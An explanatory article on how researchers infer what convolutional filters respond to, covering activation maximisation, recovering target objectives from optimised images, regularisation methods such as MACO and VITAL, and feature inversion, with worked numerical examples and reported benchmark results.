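# Inferring what a convolutional filter responds to from its activations, and scoring the result

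## Filters, responses and the two recovery problems

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images, or other data laid out on a grid, in a series of layers. Each layer applies many small grids of numbers, called filters, to the output of the previous layer. A filter tends to respond to some visual pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of fur. Training sets the numbers in the filters, but nobody labels what each filter detects, so researchers have to infer it from the network's weights and from the filter's activations, the numbers it outputs when the network processes an image.

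The inference can run in two directions. One is to start from a filter and look for an image that activates it strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit Erhan, Bengio and others with first formulating this problem in 2009. The other is to start from an image already tuned to activate some mixture of filters and work out the mixture. Reinbold and Westermann (2020) posed this reverse problem in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* and proposed a solution for certain cases.

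### From pixels to a feature response

Take a filter with three rows and three columns, and an image of five by five pixels in which 0 stands for black and 1 for white:

```
filter          image           activation map

-1  0  1        0 0 0 1 1       0 3 3
-1  0  1        0 0 0 1 1       0 3 3
-1  0  1        0 0 0 1 1       0 3 3
                0 0 0 1 1
                0 0 0 1 1
```

At each position on the image, the filter multiplies each of its nine weights by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. In the top left corner, all nine pixels are black, so the sum is 0. One column to the right, the filter's right-hand column lies over white pixels, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. After one more step, the middle column also lies over white pixels, but its weights are 0, so the sum stays at 3. The filter fits into 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 positions in each direction, so there are nine sums, which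 form a grid called the activation map.

The 3s mark where brightness rises from left to right. An edge from white to black would give −3. A uniform patch gives 0, because the left column subtracts what the right column adds, and a horizontal edge gives 0 for the same reason. In a real network, the layer also adds a constant (the bias) to every sum, and a further step often replaces negative values with zero.

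Strictly speaking, this sliding sum is a cross-correlation, and a true convolution would first flip the filter horizontally and vertically. *Convolutions for Images*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* by Zhang, Lipton, Li and Smola, explains that the choice doesn't affect the outputs, because training with true convolution would produce the same weights, flipped.

Even when the weights are known, a single activation only loosely constrains the patch. An activation of 1 from this filter could come from an edge with a third of the full contrast, or from one white pixel in the right-hand column of an otherwise black patch.

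The weights are easy to read here because a person chose them. People used to design most filters this way, according to artint.info's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, whereas networks now mostly learn them from data. *Convolutions for Images* demonstrates this learning by applying a two-weight edge filter, (1, −1), to a six-by-eight image, then training a second filter, which starts with random weights, using only the image and that output. After ten gradient updates, the second filter's weights are about 1.04 and −0.93. It is easy to recognize as an edge detector because there are only two weights and one layer.

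Reading a filter's pattern from its weights stops working further into a network. A second-layer filter multiplies activations from the first layer, so its weights apply to edges, or whatever the first layer detects, instead of brightness. It also covers more of the image. A second three-by-three filter laid over the activation map above would produce a single number that depends on all 25 pixels of the image, which are its receptive field. After a dozen layers, the weights give a person very little idea of the pattern.

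A filter produces one activation per position, but filters are easier to compare when each has a single number. The rule that reduces the map to one number is the aggregation. For the map above, taking the mean gives 18/9 = 2, while taking the value at the centre gives 3. The choice of aggregation affects how well recovery works. The aggregated activations of all the filters in a layer, in a fixed order, form the feature response, written y. Suppose the layer has one more filter, the same one turned on its side so that it responds when brightness rises from top to bottom. That filter gives 0 everywhere on this image, so with the mean as the aggregation, the feature response is y = (2, 0). In the layer of GoogLeNet (an image classifier) that Reinbold and Westermann studied first, y has 512 entries.

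### From a filter to an image, and back

Neuroscientists faced the first problem long before there were networks to study. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Images of such edges are the cell's preferred stimuli. The obvious equivalent for a network is to run many photographs through it and keep the ones that activate a filter most strongly. Nguyen and colleagues give several reasons why this is unsatisfactory. The photographs may not include the pattern the filter responds to best, and if the top one shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the filter is responding to the bird or the branch.

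The alternative is to build the image by activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation. This method starts from random pixels and changes them by gradient ascent, taking many small steps in whichever direction raises the activation. The resulting image is the optimised input, which Reinbold and Westermann call a realization.

A target objective x represents a single filter or a mixture of filters. It is a list of weights, one per filter, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. For two filters, x = (1, 0) represents the goal of driving the first filter, and x = (0.71, 0.71) represents the goal of driving both equally. Activation maximisation searches for the image whose feature response best matches x under a chosen measure.

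The second problem is to infer x, the target objective, from an optimised input and the network. Optimisation can involve chance, so the same objective can produce different images on different runs, and two different objectives may produce the same image. Reinbold and Westermann therefore define the best estimate as the x under which the given image would have been most probable. Their method relies on the optimiser stopping where it can no longer improve the objective, and does not compute this probability.

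They want x in order to compare networks. One could optimise an image for a filter in one network, then look for the mixture of filters in a second network for which the same image would be optimal. This would pair filters by the pattern they detect. The 2020 work does not achieve this, because an image that is optimal for one network generally isn't optimal for another.

### Why the strongest response can name the wrong filter

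Reinbold and Westermann reject one shortcut to the second problem, which is to run the optimised input through the network and see which entry of y is largest. An image of stripes, for example, may drive a stripe detector and a cross detector equally.

Two small filters make the case concrete (the numbers are an illustration and do not come from their work):

```
stripe detector     cross detector

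-1  1 -1            -1  1 -1
-1  1 -1             1  1  1
-1  1 -1            -1  1 -1
```

| Three-by-three patch | Stripe detector | Cross detector |
|---|---|---|
| White vertical stripe on black | 3 | 3 |
| White cross on black | 1 | 5 |
| All white | −3 | 1 |

The stripe's feature response is (3, 3), which doesn't favour either filter. But with pixels between 0 and 1, no patch drives the stripe detector above 3, while a cross drives the cross detector to 5. The stripe is therefore the best possible input for the stripe detector but only part of the best input for the cross detector.

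Reinbold and Westermann use this to propose that an image represents the filters that no other input could activate more strongly, which need not be the filters it activates most. The stripe then represents only the stripe detector, so x = (1, 0), even though y = (3, 3).

The same tie can cause errors in methods that match filters between networks by comparing their activations over a set of images. If the set contained only centred stripes of varying brightness, the two detectors above would give identical activations on every image, and such a method would wrongly match them.

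An image optimised for one output can activate another even more strongly, which is worse than a tie because choosing the largest activation then gives the wrong class. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a classifier with separate outputs for "hartebeest" and "impala", two antelopes that look alike. Optimising an image for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too.

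The proposal is a decision about how to use the word "represents", so experiments can't confirm it directly. It also applies much more clearly to optimised inputs than to any others. If the stripe's brightness is halved, the response becomes (1.5, 1.5). Other patches then activate each detector more strongly, so on a strict reading the dim stripe represents no filter. The same is presumably true of most photographs. Reinbold and Westermann claim success only for optimised inputs and leave arbitrary images to future work, which seems the right scope for the idea as it stands.

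### Cosine similarity, the Jacobian and singular vectors

A brighter image can scale up every activation at once, so a measure of how far a response is from a target must ignore overall strength. Cosine similarity does this by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of both vectors. For y = (3, 3) and x = (1, 0), the sum is 3 and the lengths are about 4.24 and 1, so the similarity is about 0.71, the cosine of 45°. Doubling y to (6, 6) doesn't change the similarity. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

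Reinbold and Westermann measured this angle for 300 optimised inputs in the 512-filter layer of GoogLeNet. The feature response lay about 45° from the target objective, with a large spread. The stripe example gives the same angle by coincidence. The response therefore carries some information about the target but is a poor estimate of it.

To do better one needs to know how the responses would change if the image changed. The Jacobian is a table of exactly that, with one row per filter and one column per pixel. For two filters and an image of two pixels it might be:

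| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Filter 2 | −9 | 10 |

Brightening pixel A by a small amount, say 0.001, raises the response of filter 1 by 0.01 and lowers that of filter 2 by 0.009. Brightening pixel B has the opposite effect. The entries hold only for small changes to this image, and a different image would have a different table.

Suppose an optimiser produced this image and we want to infer its target objective. If the target was filter 1 alone, only the first row matters. That row has length 13.5 (the square root of 10² + 9²), so the optimiser stopped when it could still have gained a lot by brightening A and darkening B. If the target was the equal mixture (0.71, 0.71), we multiply each row by 0.71 and add them. The tens and nines almost cancel, leaving about 0.71 for each pixel, a row of length 1, so changing the image would gain little. A properly working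 optimiser would therefore stop at this image if its target was the equal mixture, but not if it was filter 1.

With 512 filters, there are too many mixtures to try one by one. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, finds the best one directly. It returns a set of mutually perpendicular mixtures of the rows, called left-singular vectors, each with a singular value equal to the length of the mixed row. In the example they are (0.71, 0.71), with singular value 1, and (0.71, −0.71), with singular value 19. The vector with the smallest singular value is the unit-length mixture that comes closest to cancelling, because it leaves the shortest row. Its sign is arbitrary, since (−0.71, −0.71) cancels just as well.

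Grad-IFV, Reinbold and Westermann's method, takes this smallest vector as its estimate of the target objective, after some changes to the Jacobian. For the GoogLeNet layer, the Jacobian has 512 rows and 150,528 columns, one column for each colour value of a 224 by 224 image. The argument also requires that pixel values can both increase and decrease, but a fully white pixel can't get any brighter. Their experiments therefore optimise unbounded variables, which a squashing function converts into brightness values between 0 and 1.

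### Which problem has a known answer

An experimenter who studies the second problem can choose x, make the optimised input, withhold x from the recovery method, and then compare the method's estimate with x. The 300 inputs in the GoogLeNet experiment came from 150 randomly drawn mixtures and 150 single filters. All of these were recorded, so the error of each estimate is its angle from the true value, in degrees.

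The first problem has no answer key, because nobody knows independently what a given filter prefers. A high activation shows only that one particular image drives the filter, which is weak evidence about the pattern it prefers. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for a classifier's "bell pepper" output that activates it strongly but looks to people like high-frequency noise. They also cite a face-detecting unit that responded to both human and lion faces, so a single picture, however good, would have been an incomplete answer.

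The exceptions are filters simple enough to solve by hand. For the edge filter at the start of this section, the best patch has white under every positive weight and black under every negative one, which gives a response of 3. The weights in the middle column are 0, so the pixels under them can have any value, and even this simple filter has many equally good patches.

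## Finding an input that drives a filter

For a filter ten layers into a network, nobody can work out the best patch by hand, so a computer has to search. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, described the basic search, activation maximisation, that later methods modify:

1. Start with an image of random pixels, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
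2. Run the image through the network and read off the activation of the chosen unit (one neuron, which in a convolutional network means one filter at one position).
3. Work back through the layers to get the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation rises as that pixel gets brighter.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, leaving the network's weights alone.
5. Rescale the image, treated as a vector of pixel values, to a fixed length.
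6. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Without the rescaling, the search could keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast. Erhan and colleagues set the length to the average for their training images. They also tried keeping the pixels of digit images between 0 and 1, which gave worse results.

Their networks were small, and none was convolutional. They were trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. But the procedure works on any network whose activations have a gradient, and the loop has changed little since, though many later versions run for a fixed number of steps. For each GoogLeNet image, Reinbold and Westermann ran 3,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable, and then 500 steps of L-BFGS, which also estimates curvature and so gets closer to an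 optimum. This took about 17 seconds per image.

### A filter with an exact answer

For a single linear filter, we can check the search against the right answer. If the filter's weights are a vector w and the patch is a vector p of length 1, the response is w·p, which equals the length of w times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The response is largest when the angle is zero, so the best patch is w divided by its length.

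The edge filter's squared weights add up to 6, so its length is √6, or about 2.45. The patch of length 1 that gives the largest response, also 2.45, has −0.41 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 0.41 down the right, where negative values mean darker than mid-grey. A patch of the same length that is bright only in the right column (0.58 in each pixel) gives 1.73.

Brightness in the middle column now uses up length without raising the response, so that column must be zero and exactly one best patch remains.

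Gradient ascent finds this patch quickly, because the gradient of w·p is w wherever the search happens to be. Here is a run that starts from uniform grey and adds half of w at each step, then rescales:

| Step | Left column | Middle column | Right column | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| 2 | −0.29 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 2.34 |
| 3 | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.43 |
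| Best | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 2.45 |

Deeper filters lose the guarantee that a search will find the strongest response, because the steps between layers are nonlinear. For example, a second-layer unit might take as inputs the responses of the edge filter and of the same filter with its signs reversed. The network sets negative responses to zero, then adds the first input at full weight and the second at half weight. A bright-on-the-right edge produces a response of 2.45 in this unit. A bright-on-the-left edge produces 1.22, and any small change to that patch lowers the response. A search that starts with a patch slightly brighter on the left will therefore climb to 1.22 and stop at this local optimum. Each further layer can add more local optima.

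Erhan and colleagues expected this problem but mostly did not find it. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit, and most runs reached roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations, even in the third layer. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the units' responses had fewer peaks than one would think. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches in later networks also tend to converge on similar images.

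A filter can respond to more than one pattern. The face unit that responded to both people and lions has at least two, and repeated searches may keep finding only the easier one. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) addressed this by optimising several images at once and adding a reward for differences between them. One of their units had produced an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which looked like the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so they revised their guess to fur texture. Photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with dog-like colour and texture. The reward can also push unrelated details into the images just to make them differ.

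### Choosing what to maximise

The search maximizes a single number. This can be the activation of one neuron, in which case the pattern appears at one place in the image, or the average over a whole channel, in which case the pattern usually repeats across the image. If nothing nonlinear comes before the averaging, pixels away from the border of a large image have no effect on the edge filter's average, because the sliding filter multiplies each of them once by each of its nine weights, which add up to zero. Reinbold and Westermann avoid this by taking the maximum over each three-by-three neighbourhood of the activation map before they average.

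For a mixture of filters, they use a family of goals from Lucid, the code library that Olah and colleagues released. With target objective x and feature response y, the score is

```
S(y) = (x·y) (x·y / |y|)^k
```

The first factor measures how strongly the image drives the mixture. The second is the cosine similarity between y and x, raised to the power k, and it falls when the image also drives filters outside the mixture. Take x = (1, 0), so that only the first filter counts, and compare an image that drives both filters hard with one that drives the first a bit less but leaves the second nearly quiet:

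| Feature response | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

At k = 0 the cosine term disappears and the first image scores higher. From k = 1 upward the second image scores higher, by a margin that grows with k. A small rise d in the activation of some filter j outside the target lowers the score by a fraction of about k·y_j·d/|y|², so the penalty for activating other filters is proportional to k. In the first row with k = 2, raising the second filter's activation from 10 to 11 lowers the score by about 10%.

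Very high values of k give too much weight to direction. At k = 100, a weak response of (1, 0), which points exactly along x, would score 1, while a stronger but slightly misaligned response of (8, 2) would score about 0.4. Odd values give a positive score to a response pointing directly away from x, because both factors are negative and their product is positive. Reinbold and Westermann use k = 2 as their default.

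Nguyen and colleagues suggest another way to get a selective image: maximising the softmax, which turns a layer's activations into shares that add up to 1. They recommend it for cases like the hartebeest and the impala. Olah and colleagues found that it often works poorly, because the easiest way to raise one share is to push the others down. If two activations both equal 2, each has a share of 0.5. Lowering the second to −3 raises the first share to 0.993 without changing the first activation. The cosine term prevents this, because a cosine can't exceed 1, so S can't exceed x·y.

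### Why the search produces noise

On a modern image classifier, this search alone returns something like television static, as with the "bell pepper" image. Part of the reason is that an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to them can add up to a large increase in activation without forming a recognisable object. Suppose the gradient at each of the 150,528 values in a GoogLeNet input is 0.01 in size, with a sign that varies from pixel to pixel. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation is invisible to a person, but it raises the activation by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15.

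This explains why small changes can add up, but not why they form fine-grained patterns. Olah and colleagues suspect the patterns come from layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leave a fine grid in the gradient, but they say nobody fully understands the effect. It also seems to depend on the network. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) optimised ten images for each of 1,000 classes in a vision transformer, a network that exchanges information between image patches instead of sliding filters over them. The images had far more energy in fine detail than photographs do. The researchers did not see this in older convolutional networks such as VGG.

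The fixes all add some assumption about what images look like, and they differ in how much they assume.

**Penalties** are amounts subtracted from the activation. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. On a five-by-five image, one vertical edge from black to white adds up to 5, while a checkerboard adds up to 40, so the checkerboard needs a much higher activation to outscore the edge. Other methods penalise extreme pixel values or blur the image slightly at every step, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several of them to get more recognisable pictures. These methods can also suppress real edges and textures, which are fine detail too, so a filter for fur may end up with a picture of a smooth brown patch.

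**Random shifts** move the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the filter after being moved can build up. A one-pixel checkerboard shifted by one pixel becomes its own negative, so later steps tend to undo earlier ones, whereas a dog's ear still looks like an ear after the same shift. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

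**Fourier parametrisation** adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of such waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones a few pixels wide. The method is useful because a scaling factor makes the broad waves easier to change. If a wave's strength in the image is c times the variable that controls it, a gradient step changes the image by an amount proportional to c², because the factor enters once when computing the gradient and again when applying the step. With c equal to one over the frequency, a wave with 50 cycles across the image changes 2,500 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, for the same gradient.

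In principle, the scaled search can still reach the same images. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the scaling mainly speeds up the search or leads it to different optima, though they saw less fine noise even when they used no other remedy. The pictures change a good deal with the parametrisation, but that doesn't show whether the target objective becomes harder to recover.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) says that working in the Fourier domain inherently suppresses noise, but the procedure it describes has no scaling factor for the frequencies. Without one, a Fourier transform only describes the same image in other coordinates, and plain gradient ascent would follow the same path as it does in pixels. The random shifts, scalings and rotations in the procedure probably account for most of the noise suppression.

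Zhu and Cangelosi aimed to apply one procedure to convolutional networks and a vision transformer, including intermediate channels, which they say earlier work had neglected. That claim is hard to accept for convolutional networks, since Olah and colleagues had already published an image for every channel of GoogLeNet. Zhu and Cangelosi's pictures from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, show edges in early layers, then grids and honeycombs, then fur and eyes. Those from the transformer's first five layers start with dots and stripes and become more complex. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the pictures but do not score them.

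Using an **image generator** relies on the strongest assumptions about how the image should look. Nguyen and others trained a network to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, then searched over the code. The gradient passes back through the network under study and then the generator, so each step changes many pixels together coherently. The images have natural colours and whole objects instead of scattered fragments. But the generator has learned what photographs look like, so if the picture for a "candle" unit shows a complete candle on a table, it is hard to tell whether the table came from the unit or the generator.

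### MACO: fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues developed MACO to produce recognisable images from large networks without a generator. The method treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). Phase carries most of what people recognise. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so moving the crests destroys the edge even if every magnitude stays the same.

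MACO fixes each wave's magnitude at its average over a large collection of photographs and searches only over the phases. This prevents the usual static, because the image can't contain more fine detail than an average photograph. The search has half as many variables and needs no penalty weight. At each of 256 steps, the method adds a little random noise and feeds the network a random crop covering about a quarter of the image. It also keeps a running average of the pixel gradients and uses it to fade out regions that the search barely touched.

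For the main comparison, Fel and colleagues made 500 images per method from three networks, each image for one output class. The FID score measures the distance between the optimised images and photographs of the same classes, using another network's features, so lower is better. Another score is the share of images that a different classifier assigns to the intended class.

| Network | FID, MACO | FID, Fourier | Recognised by VGG16, MACO | Recognised by VGG16, Fourier |
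|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 64% | 30% |
| ViT | 242 | 258 | 50% | 30% |
| ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 90% | 20% |

MACO improves FID modestly and recognition by a large margin. It also did better with each of the five other classifiers tested, though sometimes narrowly (48% against 37% for MobileNet on the ViT images). In a test with 174 people, MACO helped participants predict the networks' responses, but the older Fourier method did not.

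A second experiment, which removed parts of the method one at a time, suggests that the fixed magnitudes account for only part of MACO's advantage. On FlexiViT, full MACO had an FID of 211. Without the fading, crops and noise, its FID was 325, slightly worse than the 313 of the Fourier method without its random transformations. The crops made the biggest difference, so fixing the magnitudes seems to help mainly in combination with them.

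In the same experiment, making the image more realistic lowered the target output. Full MACO drove it to 5.1, and the stripped version drove it to 11.7. If the question is which input drives a unit most, the stripped version's noisier image is the better answer. MACO searches only among images with the spectrum of an average photograph.

That restriction can hide a filter's preferred input. The best input for a filter tuned to one particular stripe width would have nearly all its energy in a single wave, and MACO can't make such an image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes need an unnatural spectrum. All their scores also come from output classes, so they provide little evidence about filters in the middle of a network, although the paper shows pictures for some intermediate channels.

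### VITAL: matching real activations

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, collect reference images for the unit. Instead of maximising an activation, they look for an image whose activations in several layers of the network have the same distribution as those of the references. For an output class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

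The method matches activations to reference values by rank. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions in the current image are 5, 1 and 3, and the sorted reference values are 0, 2 and 10. The largest activation is assigned the largest reference value as its target, the second largest gets the second largest, and so on, so the targets are 10, 0 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference between activations and targets, here (25 + 1 + 1)/3 = 9, and gradient steps on the image reduce it. With several references, the method first averages their sorted lists.

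The loss discourages the repetition common in activation maximisation. An image with twenty eyes has high values at many positions of an eye-detecting channel, whereas the photographs have high values at only a few, so the loss reduces the excess values. But sorting discards position, so the loss doesn't require the eyes to be in the right place. Görgün and colleagues found that the method has trouble with complex scenes and sometimes with anatomy, as in its image of a Persian cat.

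For inner units, matching all of a photograph's activations can also reproduce irrelevant content. Photographs that activate an ear detector, for example, tend to contain grass, so the generated image would contain grass too. Before matching, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the target unit.

Their main experiment used images of ImageNet classes. For ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, the results were:

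| Images | Classified correctly by ResNet50 | Classified correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs | not given | 69.1% |

DeepInversion is an earlier class-visualisation method that combines a class score with feature statistics. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with captions, so its results don't depend on quirks of ResNet50. VITAL's images come close to photographs when measured with CLIP, and 58 people also rated them as clearer than the alternatives.

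MACO's 29.4% in the later study is surprisingly low, given that outside classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of its ResNetV2 images in Fel and colleagues' study. Image size evidently matters, because MACO's figure in the later study fell to 2.1% at 1,024 pixels. The two studies used different image sizes and different networks, so it is safer to compare results within each study than between them.

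I would also be careful about interpreting VITAL's CLIP result, because the method is given 50 photographs of the class before it starts.

An image that shares the feature statistics of those photographs will tend to look like the class, whether or not the output unit uses everything in it. For example, Görgün and colleagues' standard image for the class "agaric" shows a whole mushroom. When they added relevance scores, the stem faded and only the cap and the colour of the spores remained, which suggests that the classifier does not use the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness to the network, and their standard class images favour interpretability.

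The results for inner units are more relevant to filters. For 90 units in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared each unit's activations on optimised images with those on the 50 photographs that activated it most. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen optimised image activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The two methods that explicitly maximise activation usually produced weaker inputs than the best photographs, at least with these settings. VITAL's images roughly matched the photographs, about as one would expect from a method that copies the statistics of strongly activating patches.

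The references can only contain patterns that occur in the photographs, so copying also brings back a limit that activation maximisation was meant to avoid. VITAL takes two to three minutes per image for inner units, compared with about 40 seconds for a class.

### Preferred images without a search for each one

Vis-Lens, the system Zhao and Wang (2026) describe in *Structured Visual Landscape*, needs only a record of how strongly the target responded to each of many images. Because it needs no gradient from the network under study, it can be used on brain regions, which are its main subject.

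Vis-Lens first uses CLIP to convert each image into 1,024 numbers. It then trains a small variational autoencoder to compress these numbers into a code and reconstruct them from it. Training pulls the codes of images that raised the target's activation towards one centre and the codes of images that lowered it towards another. The permitted spread around each centre is proportional to 1/|r|, where r is the target's response to the image, so an image with a response of 2 is allowed one-twentieth the spread of an image with a response of 0.1. This keeps weak and noisy measurements from distorting the arrangement of the codes.

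To make a preferred image, the system moves the code z of an ordinary photograph towards the centre μ, using z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z. It then decodes z′ and passes the output to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The system needs training once per target, and each new image then takes one pass instead of hundreds of gradient steps.

Zhao and Wang tested this on seven regions of the human visual system, using a model to predict brain responses instead of making new recordings. Compared with BrainACTIV, an earlier method that moves images along a single direction in CLIP's space, Vis-Lens produced larger predicted increases in three regions, smaller ones in three and the same in one. It lowered predicted activity more than BrainACTIV in all seven. This fits the design, since BrainACTIV assumes that lowering a response is the exact reverse of raising it, while Vis-Lens learns the two separately.

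There is much less evidence for artificial networks. In the comparison with BrainACTIV, Zhao and Wang show one unit from a ResNet50 trained without labels and one from a vision transformer. The ten photographs that most activated the ResNet50 unit showed green plants and insects. Vis-Lens generated similar images, which activated the unit more than BrainACTIV's did. Its images also produced higher activations in the transformer unit, but they didn't suggest a clear concept. Zhao and Wang don't compare Vis-Lens with MACO or VITAL. The images also depend on both CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which makes the earlier problem with generators worse. In a realistic image of an insect on a leaf, the legs, the leaf and the lighting may come from those models rather than the one under study.

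## Recovering a pattern from recorded responses

Vis-Lens starts from previously recorded responses, as do several older and much simpler methods. Some of these older methods reconstruct an image from a layer's activations for a single image. Others take one filter's responses to thousands of images and look for what the images that strongly activate it have in common.

### Feature inversion

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, set out to learn how much of a photograph survives in each layer of a network. They ran a photograph through the network, recorded every activation in one layer, and then searched for an image that would produce the same activations. Let p be an image, a(p) the layer's activations at all positions (with no aggregation), and a₀ the recorded activations. The search minimises

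```
E(p) = |a(p) − a₀|² / |a₀|² + λ R(p)
```

The first term is zero when the activations match exactly. R(p) is the image prior, which penalises images that don't look like photographs, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise and uses gradient descent, so whatever appears in the result comes from either the recorded activations or the prior. Replacing the first term with the negative of one filter's activation would turn the procedure into activation maximisation.

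The prior has two parts. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from the average, which stops any pixel from becoming extremely bright or dark. The other is total variation with the differences squared. Without squaring, a single jump of 1 in brightness adds as much to the penalty as ten steps of 0.1, and the reconstructions had isolated spikes. With squaring, the jump adds 1 and the ten steps together add 0.1. Squaring removes the spikes but also softens real edges.

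The prior can add features to the recovered image that don't affect the filter's activation. For example, if the three-by-three edge filter described earlier has a recorded activation of 3 and pixels are limited to the range 0 to 1, the left column must be black and the right column white, but the middle column can take any values. The squared differences between neighbouring pixels are smallest when the middle column is 0.5, so the prior alone makes it grey, and inversion returns a smooth ramp from black to white.

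Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their activations at each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, whose units each take input from the whole previous layer. They measured error as the distance between a photograph's activations and those of its reconstruction, expressed as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of different photographs.

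| AlexNet layer | Error | What the reconstruction looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 10.0% | almost a copy of the photograph |
| Convolutional 3 | 14.4% | faithful, but fuzzier |
| Convolutional 5 | 25.7% | still faithful, fuzzier again |
| Fully connected 1 | 18.6% | similar parts, not the same ones |
| Fully connected 3 | 8.5% | a sketch, sometimes with several copies of the object |

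The rows aren't strictly comparable, because λ was ten times larger for the second row than for the first, and a hundred times larger for the last three. Even so, the least faithful picture has the lowest error. The error compares activations, so 8.5% means that the last layer's activations are nearly the same for a photograph of a flamingo and a jumble of flamingo parts. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the prior, the activations still matched very well, but the images barely looked natural. A close match is therefore poor evidence that the picture is right.

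Mahendran and Vedaldi later repeated the search from several random starts to see which properties of an image a layer's responses don't determine. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016) shows four reconstructions of an abstract painting from a late convolutional layer of VGG-16. All four have the texture of the painting, but the corners, edges and colours fall in different places. In reconstructions from a fully connected layer, the patches of colour are about 70% larger than in the original.

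The 2016 work also adds a mask, which multiplies the difference a(p) − a₀ by 1 for the activations to match and by 0 for the rest, so that one can study particular filters. AlexNet's early filters form two groups, and inverting each group separately showed that one mainly carries colour, while the other carries sharp edges and brightness. Inverting with the mask narrowed to a single filter would show what that filter retains of one photograph, but the photograph may not contain the pattern that most strongly activates the filter.

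### Learning the way back

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn activations back into images. They trained it on ImageNet photographs and their activations, with squared pixel error as the loss. Under that loss, the best output is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the activations. If half of them showed a red apple and half a green one, the network would output an olive apple. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the blur in such reconstructions to this averaging.

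Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the deepest layers of AlexNet lose the original colours and positions, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox roughly recovered both, even from the last layer. Their network could in principle have produced likely colours learned from its many training photographs. It did so with descriptors computed from greyscale images, usually colouring grass and sky correctly but sometimes getting other things wrong.

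Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, and the reconstructions from AlexNet's last layer followed the change, which is evidence that the colours weren't just guessed. The reconstruction didn't depend on the network's top guesses, since most of the information it needed was in the activations outside the five largest. I think this establishes that the last layer keeps a good deal of colour information. Evidently, an image with the wrong colours can still match the activations closely enough for a gradient search to stop there, so a detail missing from an inversion isn't necessarily missing from the layer.

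Paired dictionaries are a simpler way to learn the return trip. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, describe an image p and its responses a₀ with the same short list of coefficients α:

```
p  ≈ U α
a₀ ≈ V α
```

Each column of U is a small image, and the matching column of V holds the responses that go with it. Suppose a vertical edge is paired with the responses (4, 0) and a grassy texture with (1, 2). A recorded response of (6, 2) equals 1.25 × (4, 0) + (1, 2), so the reconstruction is 1.25 times the edge image plus the texture image.

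Vondrick and colleagues learned the dictionaries U and V by fitting them to millions of patches and their responses, with a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients that pushes most of them to zero. This took a few hours. Inverting a new response means finding a sparse α for which Vα is close to a₀, which takes seconds. The method never needs a gradient through the feature function, so it works even where no gradient exists.

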